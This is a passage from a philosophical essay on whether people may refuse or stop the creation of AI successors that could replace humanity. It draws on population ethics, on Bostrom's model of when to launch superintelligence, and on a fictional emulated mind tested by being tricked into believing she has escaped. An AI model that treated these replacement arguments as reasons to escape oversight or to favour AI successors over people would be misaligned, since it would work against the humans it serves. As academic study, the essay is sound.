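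McMahan observes that many people are appalled by the prospect of human extinction, both for the sake of the last generation and because so many good lives would never happen. The weaker asymmetry fits this reaction. Someone who opposes successors out of concern for humanity's future may well share it. If so, they will find it difficult to deny that the absence of successors would matter too, since by assumption successors' lives would be even better.

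### Killing and failing to create

If there is a reason to create good lives, perhaps it could justify killing people to make room for them. In *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer calls a being *replaceable* if it can be permissible to kill it painlessly, provided that the killer creates another being whose life will contain at least as much good. Singer thinks that animals and newborn babies are replaceable if they have no awareness of themselves. He denies that persons are replaceable, because they want to go on living. Shiller doesn't propose killing anyone, but someone who wanted to build AI successors sooner might ask why he shouldn't kill one human to create ten beings with better lives.

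McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally “Replaceable”?*, examines Singer's defence of the view that persons are not replaceable. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart had asked why a new person's satisfied desires could not make up for a dead person's frustrated ones. Singer answered that creating a desire and then satisfying it brings no net gain, which is why people do not make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water in the house. McMahan objects that if this were true of all desires, satisfying them could never make anyone's life good. Babies are born without desires, so satisfying the desires they later formed would only return them to where they started. Singer adds that pleasure, love and friendship have value of their own, which is why it is permissible to have children. But then enough new people enjoying these things could outweigh one person's desire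 to live, and persons would be replaceable.

McMahan's own explanation starts from the strength of someone's interest in her future, which depends on how good that future would be and how closely her present mind is connected to her later one, for example by memories and plans. A newborn baby has few such connections, so McMahan thinks its interest in continuing to live is weak. He accepts the unpopular conclusion that some newborn babies with serious incurable conditions are replaceable. The language teacher has forty years of work behind her and a pupil coming on Thursday, so her interest is strong. There is more reason to respect a strong interest like hers than to produce the same amount of good by creating somebody. For example, saving a woman of 20 so that she lives to 80 seems more important than creating someone who will live to 60, although either would add sixty years of good life.

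But enough weaker reasons can still outweigh a stronger one. If a unit of well-being in an existing life counts fifty times as much as a unit in a new one, the woman's life counts as 50, and the ten successors' lives still count as 1,000. McMahan recognises this problem, so he also relies on a constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. He does not think the constraint is absolute, but he expects that in practice it will never be permissible to replace a person.

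The constraint also protects successors once they exist, because they too would be persons with plans. Nobody may delete ten of them to make room for ten happier ones. But the constraint cannot protect successors who never exist. So someone who accepts McMahan's view can forbid a builder to kill the woman for the successors' sake and still allow her to stop him from creating them.

In *Saving Lives vs Creating Lives*, Chappell (2022) explains the contrast by distinguishing two kinds of reasons. People have a reason to save a child for her own sake, and an impersonal reason because her life would add something good to the world. Only the impersonal reason applies to creating a child. That is why contraception is not murder, and why paying for fertility treatment is no substitute for buying malaria nets.

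When a commenter asked what fraction of the value of saving a life belongs to the impersonal reason, Chappell said he was most comfortable with about a half but could be persuaded of anything from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Even at 0.2, the successors' 1,000 units would count as 200, against 1 for the woman. Chappell adds that an enormous number of weak impersonal reasons could make it wrong to let humanity die out, although this would wrong nobody in particular. So if the government stops the project, it may give up something very valuable even though it harms no successor.

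### The loss to others falls to zero

The earlier calculations with Scheffler's rule put the loss to the ten successors at 1,000 units. If beings who never exist lose nothing, that loss is 0.

The woman whose neighbour's project would use up the resources that keep her alive loses 1 unit if she lets him finish. The successors lose 0 if she stops him, so she has to let him finish for their sake only if 0 is greater than M × 1, which is never true. Letting him finish would still make the world 999 units better, but the rule also requires a large enough loss to others, and their loss of 0 doesn't meet that requirement.

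The neighbour does lose something. Suppose that abandoning the project makes him 0.05 units worse off.

| Act | Smallest M if possible successors can lose 1,000 units | Smallest M if they lose nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to die for ten successors | 1,000 | Any |
| Refusing peaceful replacement, at a cost to her of 0.1 | 10,000 | Any |
| Stopping the neighbour to save her own life | About 1,000 | 0.05 |
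| Sabotaging a distant project that would cost her 0.001 | About 1,000,000 | 50 |
| Deleting ten existing successors to save her own life | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An M of 1 gives one's own interests no extra weight, so the woman could stop her neighbour even while counting his interests equally with hers. A pure-cost prerogative now distinguishes sharply between stopping a project and deleting successors who already exist, which it could not do when the losses were the same. But it no longer gives much protection to projects that threaten nobody. An M of only 50, far less than the nurse needed for her seaside holiday, lets a woman sabotage a distant project because she mildly dislikes it. She would need no larger an M if the project were going to create a billion successors, because on this view successors who never exist lose nothing. Many people would find that much too lenient.

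She harms none of the successors by stopping the project, so the no-harm prerogative does not forbid it on their account either. The prerogative may still forbid her to wreck the neighbour's workshop, if that harms the neighbour.

### What a defender of the successors must deny

A defender of the successors could argue that even beings who never exist can lose something. Holtug (2001), in *On the value of coming into existence*, argues that existing can be better for a person than never existing, and that never existing can, in an important sense, harm her. If Holtug is right, the loss is 1,000 again, and the woman needs an M of about 1,000 to stop her neighbour.

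If never existing is a harm, it is hard to say who suffers it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that everything that could exist does exist in some sense, including merely possible people who never live. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz doubt that this would help, because even if there are such people, they could hardly have more than a merely possible level of well-being, and it would be strange to say that being merely possible is bad for them.

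If never existing harms those who would have had excellent lives, there would also be far too many victims. A builder who chooses one design for his ten successors leaves millions of other designs unused, so he would harm vastly more beings than he benefits. Parents would likewise harm all the children they might have had instead. The government could fairly ask why the beings it prevents from existing matter more than those the builder passes over.

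The defender's more promising reply is to accept that nobody loses, but argue that a person's permission to favour herself can be limited even when there is no loss to anybody. Scheffler's original wording from 1982 would allow this, because it is based on the overall shortfall instead of the loss to others. When a stranger is drowning, the two versions of the rule give much the same answer, since the outcome is worse mainly because the stranger dies. They give different answers when nobody exists to suffer the loss, because the shortfall on the original wording is still about 999 units. The woman therefore needs an M of about 999 to be permitted to stop her neighbour.

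This protects the successors only from people who have too little at stake to justify stopping them. As before, any M that lets the woman refuse to die for the ten also lets her stop her neighbour when his project would kill her. The no-harm prerogative would not forbid stopping him either, because this would make the outcome worse but harm no successor. To forbid prevention while permitting refusal, the defender would have to show that it can be wrong to stop a good life from beginning even when this does not harm the one who would have lived it.

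## Reasons that need no victim: the non-identity problem

### Using up the resources

In 1984 Derek Parfit described a choice that seems wrong even though it makes nobody worse off. A community can conserve its natural resources or exploit them. If it exploits them, life will be slightly better for about two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. But the choice affects who will be born, because it changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive. Nobody alive in the distant future would have existed if the community had chosen differently. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

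Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, assigns figures to this depletion case. For simplicity, suppose each group has a hundred people and the figures are group totals.

| Choice | Present people | Future group A | Future group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 100 | Never exist | 100 |
| Exploit | 110 | 50 | Never exist |

If the community exploits, the present people gain 0.1 units each. The people in group A get half a unit each, enough for lives worth living. They could not have had more, because if the community had conserved, group B would have existed instead. The people in group B never exist. So nobody can complain of being worse off, yet most people think the community should conserve.

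The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* presents the problem as a clash between three beliefs, at least one of which must be false. They are that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody, that giving someone a flawed but worthwhile life does not make things worse for her if she could have had no other, and that choices like exploiting the resources are wrong. David Boonin rejects the third. He suspects that people confuse the case with ordinary ones, in which low well-being is a sign that somebody has lost something. But philosophers who know the distinction well still tend to think that the community should conserve the resources. The more common response is to reject the first belief and accept that an act can be wrong without having a victim.

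Like Shiller's polluters, the depletion case makes "nobody was harmed" a weak defence for a government that stops a project to build ten successors, but it doesn't show that the government acts wrongly. Somebody lives in the future whichever option the community picks, so perhaps depletion is wrong because it fills the future with worse lives than it could have had, and not because good lives are missing. The government's conduct resembles depletion only if somebody else lives in the successors' place.

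### Future humans are possible people too

If people keep the Earth for humanity, the resources that successors would have used usually go to later generations of humans. In the running example, the resources for a hundred humans could instead support a thousand successors with 100 units each.

| Choice | People alive now | Future humans | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make way for successors | 100 | Never exist | 100,000 |
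| Keep the Earth for humans | 110 | 100 | Never exist |

The extra 10 units for people alive now come from the 0.1 units that each would lose if she had no descendants and humanity gave up its place. The choice has the same structure as depletion, but the gap between the two futures is much larger. People who keep the Earth for humans make themselves slightly better off and leave behind a population far worse off than the one they could have left.

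Our great-grandchildren haven't been conceived yet, so they don't exist any more than the AI successors do. The choice is between two possible populations, neither of which is attacking the other. A mother may defend the child she has against a successor who would take his food, but she can't defend a great-granddaughter in the same way. If humanity makes way, the great-granddaughter will never exist, so she can't be harmed.

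The argument that prevention has no victim also applies to future humans. If those who never exist lose nothing, peaceful replacement doesn't wrong the humans who would have been born later. If they do lose something, each successor prevented from existing loses a hundred times as much as each human. Kulveit's objection to deciding on extinction for later generations requires possible people to count before they exist, in which case possible successors presumably count too.

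A ban on successors would not rescue any particular future humans. It would close companies and send engineers to other cities, where they would marry different people and have different children. Within a few centuries, everyone alive would owe their existence to the ban. They might be grateful for it, but it would not have saved them from danger, because without it they would never have existed.

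### Replacing one human at a time

If a choice can be wrong without a victim, it matters which population would be better. Hong shows that most theories of value favour the successors. He considers a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, which uses the same figures as the running example and holds that replacing one happy human with ten successors always makes the population better.

Beneficent Replacement implies that a population of a hundred humans would be better if one of them were replaced by ten successors, and better again with each further replacement. After a hundred replacements, there would be a thousand successors and no humans. If each population is better than the one before, this last population must be better than the first. Nobody can therefore accept Beneficent Replacement and also hold that the best future has some humans in it.

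Most theories do accept it. The *total view* adds up everyone's well-being, and the *average view* divides that total by the number of people. *Prioritarianism* gives more weight to benefits for the worse off, for example by taking the square root of each person's well-being before adding. Hong also considers a version that ignores any well-being above the human level.

| Theory | 100 humans | 99 humans, 10 successors | 1,000 successors |
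|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 1,099 | 100,000 |
| Average | 1 | About 10 | 100 |
| Prioritarian (square root) | 100 | 199 | 10,000 |
| Prioritarian, capped at the human level | 100 | 109 | 1,000 |

The cap doesn't save humanity because ten lives at the human level still count for more than one. Critical-level theories count a life as an improvement only if its well-being exceeds some threshold. They fail too unless the threshold is extremely high, in which case they favour having nobody at all.

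Person-affecting views can resist this argument only in a strong form. A weak version says that replacement is no better in one respect, since it is better for nobody, but allows that it might be better overall. A strong version says that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Hong argues that the strong version makes nearly all the populations in the sequence *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose that a world with one new successor were exactly as good as the world without her. Making her a hundred times happier would then make her world better than the world without her, even though it is better for nobody who would exist without her, which the strong version rules out.

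Someone who claims she is permitted to favour herself can accept the whole proof, because it ranks outcomes and doesn't establish what she must give up to produce the best one. But she can't say that the world would be worse without humans unless she rejects Beneficent Replacement.

### Humanity as a group

Hong rejects it by giving weight to groups as well as individuals. He asks whether to preserve a habitat that gives a hundred polar bears 5 units of well-being each per year, or to build a mall that gives a thousand people 1 unit each per year. The mall would produce twice as much well-being, but many people would save the bears. Hong's explanation is that well-being counts for more when it goes to a group that has less of it in total, though the value of biodiversity could also explain the choice.

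His theory, Group Prioritarianism, adds up the well-being within each group, applies a function such as the square root to each total, and then adds the results. Suppose there are enough resources for 1,001 humans. If humans keep everything, the world scores about 32. If successors get everything, it scores about 1,000.5. But if one human keeps her share and successors get the other thousand, the score is √1 + √1,000,000, or 1,001, the highest possible. Full replacement is no longer best, but only about one human in a thousand remains. Dividing the resources that now support eight billion people in this way would shrink humanity to about eight million.

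A function that flattens faster gives humans more. With a logarithm, the best division gives each group half. But this is because a logarithm makes the division independent of how efficiently each group uses resources, so humans would get half whether successors were twice as well off or a million times as well off. And if the successors formed ninety-nine separate civilizations, each counted as a group, the same formula would leave humans with 1%.

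Hong adds that creating a new group makes the world neither better nor worse. Without this rule, a government could improve the world by oppressing bald people just enough to make them a separate group. A single population with 1,000 units scores about 32 on the square-root formula, while two groups with 500 and 490 score about 44. Under the rule, the oppression no longer counts as an improvement, but it doesn't count as making the world worse either, which Hong admits is an unsavoury result.

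For successors, the rule seems to make too much depend on whether one has already been switched on. Stopping the first project leaves the world no worse, because successors are not yet a group. Once they are, the square-root formula would give them nearly everything, and stopping the next project makes the world worse. A person who accepts the theory and wants to keep more than a thousandth of the Earth for humans should therefore stop the first successor from existing.

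The theory also depends heavily on what counts as a group. If every individual is a group of one, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and full replacement is best again. If humans and successors together are one group, it becomes something like the total view, with the same result. Hong suggests that a division matters when it helps explain large differences in well-being, but he thinks we can't fully settle which groups matter without asking how we think resources should be divided. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory one already likes, but it won't persuade Shiller, who doesn't think resources should be set aside for humans.

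The theory also gives some strange verdicts. Hong accepts that whether to give a chocolate bar to an Egyptian or to an equally well-off foreigner could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. He is more worried by a case with a handful of royals and an astronomically large population whose lives are barely worth living. The theory can favour creating one more royal, with a merely decent life, over doubling the well-being of everyone in the larger population. He suggests changing how well-being adds up within a group, or else accepting the verdict, since "sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival."

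### Amy, Bobby and a shared Earth

Perhaps people may ignore the better outcome, because nobody ever has to create a happy person. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues that this permission leads to trouble however one develops it. He starts with a choice between creating Amy with a life worth 1 and creating Bobby with a life worth 100. Let Amy be a future human and Bobby a successor. (Thornley intends 1 to be a barely good life, but the argument has the same structure if it is an ordinary human one.)

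*Narrow* views allow either choice, which is convenient for anyone who wants to keep the Earth for humans, since she can choose Amy without giving a reason. Thornley's Expanded Non-Identity case adds a third option, which in the case of AI successors would be sharing the Earth.

| Option | Amy (human) | Bobby (successor) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1 | Never exists |
| Successors only | Never exists | 100 |
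| Shared Earth | 10 | 10 |

A narrow view that still permits humans only lets people choose a future that is worse for Amy than sharing, even though sharing would also be perfectly equal and would add only a good life. Amy could ask why her life is a tenth as good as it might have been. She probably would not be convinced by the answer that improving it meant also creating Bobby, and that this was objectionable because Bobby could have had an even better life without her.

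If the view permits sharing, it lets people reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 in order to create Amy with a mediocre life, also at 10. Even total utilitarianism forbids that, since total welfare falls from 100 to 20.

The remaining possibility is that "successors only" is the only permissible option. In that case, "humans only" was permissible until sharing became possible and then became wrong, even though sharing is itself wrong. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and says that in that case he'll have the blueberry. It is hard to believe that a government that wanted to keep the Earth for humans could make its choice permissible again by destroying the research on how humans and successors might live together.

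*Wide* views avoid the problem by requiring people to create Bobby when the only options are creating him or creating Amy. But they still permit people to create nobody when the choice is about Amy alone or Bobby alone. In Thornley's Two-Shot Non-Identity case, people first decide whether to create Amy at 1, then decide whether to create Bobby at 100. If they create Amy and decline to create Bobby, the result is the same one that was wrong to choose in the single choice between Amy and Bobby.

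The same problem arises in the reverse order. Suppose that a state blocks a successor civilization whose members would have had lives worth 100, and thirty years later creates a more obedient civilization whose members have lives worth 10. On a *permissive* wide view, this is permissible because each decision was permissible when the state made it. But if one treaty had banned the first civilization and authorised the second, signing it would have been wrong. A state could then avoid wrongdoing by passing two laws instead of one. In Thornley's version, two levers control who exists, and pulling both is wrong if someone has tied them together but permissible if they are separate.

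On a *restrictive* wide view, the sequence is wrong in either form. A state that has blocked the better civilization may not create the lesser one, even if everyone in it would be glad to be alive. The same rule would forbid people to have children if their country had ever turned away successors, since the children's lives would be worse than the ones it had prevented. People would therefore have to know their country's history to tell whether they may have children.

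Intermediate views hold that it matters whether the state foresaw or intended the later decision. Thornley shows that these views can't avoid the problem entirely. Suppose it is wrong to pull both levers when they are tied together. If the string makes no moral difference, then it is also wrong to pull the second lever after the first. If past choices make no moral difference either, then it is wrong to pull the second lever whether or not the first was pulled. But pulling the second lever means declining to create Bobby, which every person-affecting view was supposed to permit. So anyone who holds a wide view must let permissibility depend on the string or on past choices.

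What people ought to do sometimes does depend on the past, as when someone has made a promise. But a promise gives the other person a claim, and the earlier choice about Amy gives Bobby no such claim. Thornley concludes that people are required to create happy people when all else is equal. All else is seldom equal for successors, because they would use land and electricity that could go to other things, and many people would mind losing humanity's place. So if Thornley is right, there is some reason to create successors and some reason not to stop them, but his argument does not establish how much people must give up to bring them about.

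### Reasons that depend on someone's existing

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, tries to explain why people need not create happy lives but should still conserve in the depletion case. He holds that reasons to give someone well-being are conditional on her existence. In his thesis, *'Making people happy, not making happy people'*, he compares this with promising. Nobody has a reason to promise a neighbour a cake just to add a kept promise to the world, but anyone who promises one should bake it. Likewise, nobody has to create a person so that her life can go well, but anyone who creates her takes on a standard to meet. When choosing which of two possible people to create, one has a reason to create the person for whom one can better meet that standard.

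On this view, if a government blocks successors and future humans will live on the land instead, it is choosing between two populations and has a reason to choose the better-off one. That reason doesn't apply if the land will stay empty. Stopping successors would therefore be easier to justify on a dead planet, where nobody would replace them, than on Earth. This is the opposite of the usual compromise, in which humans keep the Earth and let successors have the distant stars.

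A defender of humanity might reply that humans and successors must meet different standards. Someone can keep a promise to bake a cake just as fully as a promise to build a cathedral, and perhaps a happy human life meets the human standard as fully as a successor's life meets the successor standard. The defender could then prefer future humans to successors and still condemn exploiting the community's resources, because groups A and B are both human and B's lives meet the human standard better. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, doubts that even two people's standards are of the same kind in the sense Frick needs, which may help the defender. But the reply is hard to reconcile with the assumption that successors resemble humans in every respect that matters morally. If successors enjoy friendship and fear pain as humans do, it isn't clear why 1 unit should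 be a full success for a human and a disaster for a successor.

Frick's account has other difficulties. *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that he treats two questions as one: whether a reason concerns a particular individual, and whether it arises only once she exists. A builder might care about each possible successor for that successor's own sake before any of them exists. Thornley points out that Frick's rule for choosing between two possible people doesn't apply in the Two-Shot case, because the first person already exists by the second decision.

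Caspar Hare's solution is to care about whoever fills a role. Parfit described a 14-year-old girl who has a baby now instead of waiting. Her baby is no worse off, since a child born later would have been a different child, but "her first child" has a worse start in life than "her first child" would have had if she had waited. Similarly, "whoever lives on Earth in 2300" would be better off if successors lived there.

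What Hare's idea implies depends largely on how we describe the role that successors would fill. "Our biological descendants in 2300" would not be better off if successors replaced them, because nobody would fit that description. Shiller can call successors our children and his opponents can call them our machines, but neither label shows what we owe them. Parfit objected that no familiar moral principle lets us conclude from such descriptions that an act is wrong. If a successor project would use a distant planet where nobody else would live, stopping it would leave the role empty, so Hare's idea gives no reason against stopping it.

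### Suffering counts, happiness excuses

Pummer distinguishes reasons that can *require* an act from reasons that can only *permit* one. The fact that an act would save a stranger's life is a requiring reason to do it. If the rescuer would lose her legs, that is a permitting reason not to, so she may refuse, but she may also go ahead. Pummer argues similarly that suffering in a future life is a requiring reason not to create it, while happiness is only a permitting reason to create it. A couple may therefore have a child who would have sixty happy years and six months of suffering, but they don't have to.

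Suppose that they could instead create Bobby, with sixty happy years and no suffering. Amy's suffering counts against creating her, and her happiness no longer makes up for it, because Bobby would have just as much. So they may create nobody or create Bobby, but it would be wrong to create Amy. This explains why a community should conserve its resources, as long as conserving would lead to lives with less suffering. The explanation rests on a complaint Amy could make about her pain, even though she is glad overall to be alive.

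Pummer's view is awkward for anyone who hopes to use it to defend humanity. On this view, successors' happiness alone never requires anyone to create them or let them exist, so a person may decline to build them. But human lives contain suffering, and successors are assumed to have at least as much happiness and less suffering. If the resources will go to either a human child or a successor, the view therefore counts against having the child.

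A couple who would be desolate without children presumably have a strong permitting reason to have one, though Pummer leaves open how to weigh the interests of existing people against reasons about possible people. But the justification for having the child then rests on the couple's own longing, not on anything about the child or humanity.

Pummer's view would be more favorable to humans if their lives contained no suffering. If Amy would have forty happy years and Bobby sixty, with no pain in either life, he thinks that people may create either. Many readers will find that hard to accept, but Pummer suspects that they are imagining an ordinary life with its usual troubles, and asks them to picture someone who is never even slightly bored. When both lives contain the same amount of suffering, he thinks that Bobby's extra happiness can partly *silence* the reason against creating him, which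 makes it wrong to create Amy instead. He offers this as a supplement to his view, and admits that exactly how silencing works is still an open question.

### All or nothing

The philosopher Joe Horton raised a puzzle about when people may refuse to make a sacrifice. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* describes his case, in which two children will die unless a woman sacrifices her arms. She can save neither, one, or both. It seems that she may save neither, because losing her arms is a great sacrifice. It also seems wrong to save only one, since saving both would require no greater sacrifice.

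Gordon-Solmon (2020) puts the case in terms of a prerogative that protects only the woman's arms. If she gives them up anyway, the prerogative no longer excuses her from saving the second child.

This limits what people can do with a permission to refuse successors. Suppose a woman owns a data centre that could run ten successors with lives worth 100 each, or ten more obedient ones with lives worth 10. She may keep the data centre for herself, but if she gives it up, her permission to favour herself doesn't let her choose the obedient ones, because she makes the same sacrifice either way. The same goes for a state that blocks a neighbour's successors and then uses the confiscated chips to run a less happy civilization of its own. The state could answer that obedient successors are safer for its citizens, in which case running the happier ones would require a real extra sacrifice, but a mere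 preference for being obeyed is a much weaker excuse.

If saving neither child is permissible and saving one is wrong, a person who refuses to save both seems to do better by letting both die. The article's solution to this puzzle is a *conditional permission*. Saving one is wrong, but given that she won't save both, she may save one or neither. Similarly, a state determined to block the better civilization may use the chips for the lesser one instead of leaving them idle, but this permission doesn't justify blocking the better one.

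The cases differ because the second child exists and will die, while the happier successors never exist. Someone who thinks their absence gives nobody any reason at all can deny that choosing the obedient ones is wrong. But if there is an impersonal reason to prefer the happier ones, it doesn't have to be strong. When two options are equally demanding, even a very weak reason can decide between them.

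### How much an impersonal reason can demand

The strength of the prerogative, M, matters when the better outcome requires a larger sacrifice. In Hong's version of the depletion case, conserving leaves the present people 10 units worse off and makes the world 40 units better overall. Scheffler's 1982 wording compares the shortfall with the agent's own loss, so if we treat the present people as one agent, an M of 4 permits them to exploit. With an M of 1,000, which the nurse needed for her seaside holiday, the community may exploit unless the damage lasts for more than two hundred generations, or roughly five thousand years. Scheffler's 1992 wording counts only losses to others, so any M permits the community to exploit, because nobody loses anything if it does.

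Most people would condemn the community much sooner than that. Either M is far smaller in this case, or something besides the missing well-being makes exploiting wrong. Woollard argues for the second explanation in *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?*, at least when present people pollute. She imagines another Earth where nobody has polluted, but a supervolcano will cause the same warming in 300 years. Preventing this would take as much effort as stopping our pollution. The difference in well-being is the same on both planets, so a purely impersonal principle treats the two cases alike. But Woollard thinks that having to make a significant sacrifice could excuse people from dealing with the volcano, while it would not excuse us for polluting.

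Her explanation, like Harman's, is that polluters *harm* the future people who fall ill or lack what they need. She admits that harm is easier to justify when it doesn't leave the person harmed worse off. Suppose an enemy is about to shoot Victor, and Adam can save Sarah's life only by doing something that kills Victor first. Adam may do it, but he may not do it just to spare Sarah a scraped knee, so there is still a moral reason not to kill Victor even though he would have died anyway.

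This supports the case for stopping successors, since a successor who never exists can't suffer such harm. If future humans live in her place, they will sometimes get ill, but the official who closed the laboratory won't have caused their illnesses. Woollard suggests that a time traveller from the polluted century could legitimately attack us to prevent the pollution, but no traveller could come from a civilization that never existed. So the harm that makes polluting especially hard to justify is absent, and only the impersonal reason remains.

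But even a weak reason becomes strong when enough good is at stake. On the invented figures, keeping the Earth for a hundred humans makes the world 99,890 units worse and benefits the people now alive by 10 units. On the 1982 wording, justifying this requires an M of nearly 10,000. If impersonal reasons have only a fifth of their usual weight, about the lowest figure Chappell would accept, it still requires an M of about 2,000, twice what the nurse needed.

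Some philosophers would limit impersonal reasons more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Principle N, proposed by Allen Buchanan and colleagues, which forbids people to let their children or other dependants suffer seriously or miss out on a great deal of good, even if avoiding this means having different children. But it applies only if they can avoid such outcomes without changing how many people will exist and without a substantial burden on anyone. The principle would seldom require anybody to make way for successors, since losing one's life, or one's hope of descendants, is a substantial burden to many people. The condition about numbers is harder to defend here. Because of it, the principle might count against denying the Earth to a hundred successors but not to a thousand, although losing the thousand would be worse for the world.

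None of this supports a special ban on prevention. An impersonal reason depends on how much better the world could have been, which is the same whether people refuse to build successors or stop others from building them. Woollard doubts that impersonal value could ever support a constraint, because she thinks any justification for a constraint has to appeal at least partly to the victim.

Suppose a woman's neighbour needs her field for a project, and she can end the project either by refusing to sell or by wrecking his workshop. Either would be equally bad for her. The impersonal reason counts equally against both. If she may refuse to sell but may not wreck the workshop, the difference must come from what she does to the neighbour.

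## Those who already exist when development is halted

Others besides the neighbour already exist when his project stops. Some people may be ill and waiting for cures that advanced AI could find, and some AI systems may already be running. They can all lose something, even if successors who never exist lose nothing.

### Patients and cures

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how soon people alive today should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). He considers only their interests, not those of future generations or any AI systems with moral status. He thinks AI development is more like risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette, to which critics often compare it. His reason is that about 170,000 people already die every day.

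In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. Superintelligence would lead to medicine that keeps everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has probability x of killing everyone at once, each person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years if it is launched and 40 if it never is. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as x is below about 97%.

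That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people would gain only 20 years each, the highest acceptable risk is a third. It also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3% a year, as Bostrom assumes in some versions, the highest acceptable risk under his formulas is about 44%. He also points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately.

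People could also wait, which would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but others would die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait in the model without discounting is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the optimal wait is a little over nine years.

These waits are probably too short. In the model, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. That fits the average time people have left to live, but it would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, when the real number is about 62 million (170,000 a day). Putting the real death rate into Bostrom's formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, because the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age, but a halt of several years could well be in most people's interest if the risk is really 20%. Bostrom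 advises readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate on the specific numbers.

The average also hides a conflict between people with few years left and people with many. Suppose again that success would add 20 years to each life. A man with five years left would then have 25, so launching raises his life expectancy if the risk is below 80%. A woman with sixty years left would have 80, so launching raises hers only if the risk is below 25%. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and he argues that giving priority to the worst off favours launching sooner.

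But a heart patient risks only her own life, whereas whoever launches superintelligence also risks the life of the young woman who said no. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, finds the case for speeding up abhorrent in present circumstances. He worries that AI might kill him before he is 65, and if he is right about the risk, a halt protects him.

### Withholding a cure and blocking one

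Suppose a woman has a disease that will kill her in five years. A company is building an AI that would find a cure in three years, and she would then live another thirty. If the project stops, she dies 28 years earlier than she otherwise would have. Whoever stops it therefore makes her worse off, which they can't do to a successor who never exists.

Whether anybody *deprives* her of the cure depends on who stops the project. If the company gives up, it withholds a benefit it never owed her, like the woman on the quay who pulls back her own rope. If a state stops a company that wants to continue, the state is like someone who holds back the fisherman's arm. By most tests for distinguishing doing from allowing, the state then does more than withhold a benefit.

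Blocking other people's help may still be justified. A medicines regulator does this whenever it keeps an untested drug off the market. Some patients may die who would have lived, but most people accept this because the drug might kill others. The case for a regulator is stronger when the danger extends to people who never agreed to take the drug, as it would with superintelligence. But this defence depends on the danger. If a state bans a safe project because its citizens would rather not share the world with successors, it can't justify the ban to the patient as a way of protecting lives.

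The patients' losses also count against someone who stops a project for her own sake. Suppose a woman mildly dislikes a distant project and loses 0.001 units if it continues. If successors who never exist lose nothing, she needs an M of only 50 to sabotage it. If the project would also have cured a hundred patients, each of whom loses half a unit if it stops, she needs an M of about 50,000. If she had to stop the project to save her own life, she would need an M of about 50.

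A ban on successors need not be a ban on cures, however. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, suggest a worldwide moratorium on systems more advanced than the current leaders that would still allow narrow AI tools. If such tools could find the cure, a state could prevent successors at little cost to the patients. If only something like a successor could find it, the ban would cost them a great deal. (Even then, a successor with plans of her own might not want to spend her life on human medicine.)

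### People whose plans depend on building

Some people would lose money or standing if development stopped. Bostrom mentions profit, glory and influence among the personal reasons for wanting AI sooner. A state could compensate engineers for lost wages and investors for lost capital, but compensating someone for the loss of her life's work would be much harder. An engineer who has spent twenty years trying to build successors may lose as much from a ban as the language teacher would if there were no more children to teach. The earlier figure of 0.05 units for the neighbour would then be far too low.

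Preventing someone from existing can be a disaster for those who wanted to create her. If a state sterilises a couple against their will, it harms them terribly, whether or not the child they would have had loses anything. An engineer who thinks of successors as her children might feel the loss of a project in a similar way. But closing her laboratory does not injure her body, and she can usually still have a family and other work. Few of her colleagues are likely to feel the loss as strongly.

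Her interest in building also counts for less when the project threatens other people. A demolition crew may badly need work, but that is hardly a reason to let them knock down an occupied house. Whether builders have a right to continue is a separate question from how much they would lose by stopping.

Harm to people's hopes is harder to assess than harm to their careers. A man who has never worked on AI may hope that minds far better than ours will fill the galaxy after his death. If a government makes this impossible and he never finds out, it is unclear whether he is any worse off. The same goes for a woman who hopes that humans will still be here in ten thousand years. If events that people never learn about can make their lives go worse, both hopes count. If not, a ban doesn't harm him in this way, and a replacement of humanity that began long after her death wouldn't harm her either.

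### When stopping a project destroys someone

In the cases so far, the successors begin to exist only when their builder switches them on. Bradley and Saad describe a project with no such moment. In their story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind uses scans of thousands of volunteers to emulate a human brain on a computer. The emulation is called Emma.

Emma's settings start as an average of many brains, and her processing is so incoherent that she can hardly be said to believe or want anything. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis. After roughly another million, she thinks clearly. OpenMind then tests whether she would turn against humans. It tricks her into believing she has escaped, and when she chooses badly, it erases her memory and adjusts her. It also routinely deletes entire copies of her.

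Emma is fictional, and Bradley and Saad do not present her treatment as typical. But her story shows how a mind might exist long before its builders finish it. Engineers train an AI system by running it, so a government that stops a project a week before completion may be stopping someone who has already had millions of years of experience.

If OpenMind stops for good, what it does to Emma depends on how far she has developed.

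| Stage | Who exists | Effect of stopping for good |
|---|---|---|
| A design on a disk | Nobody | Prevents someone from existing |
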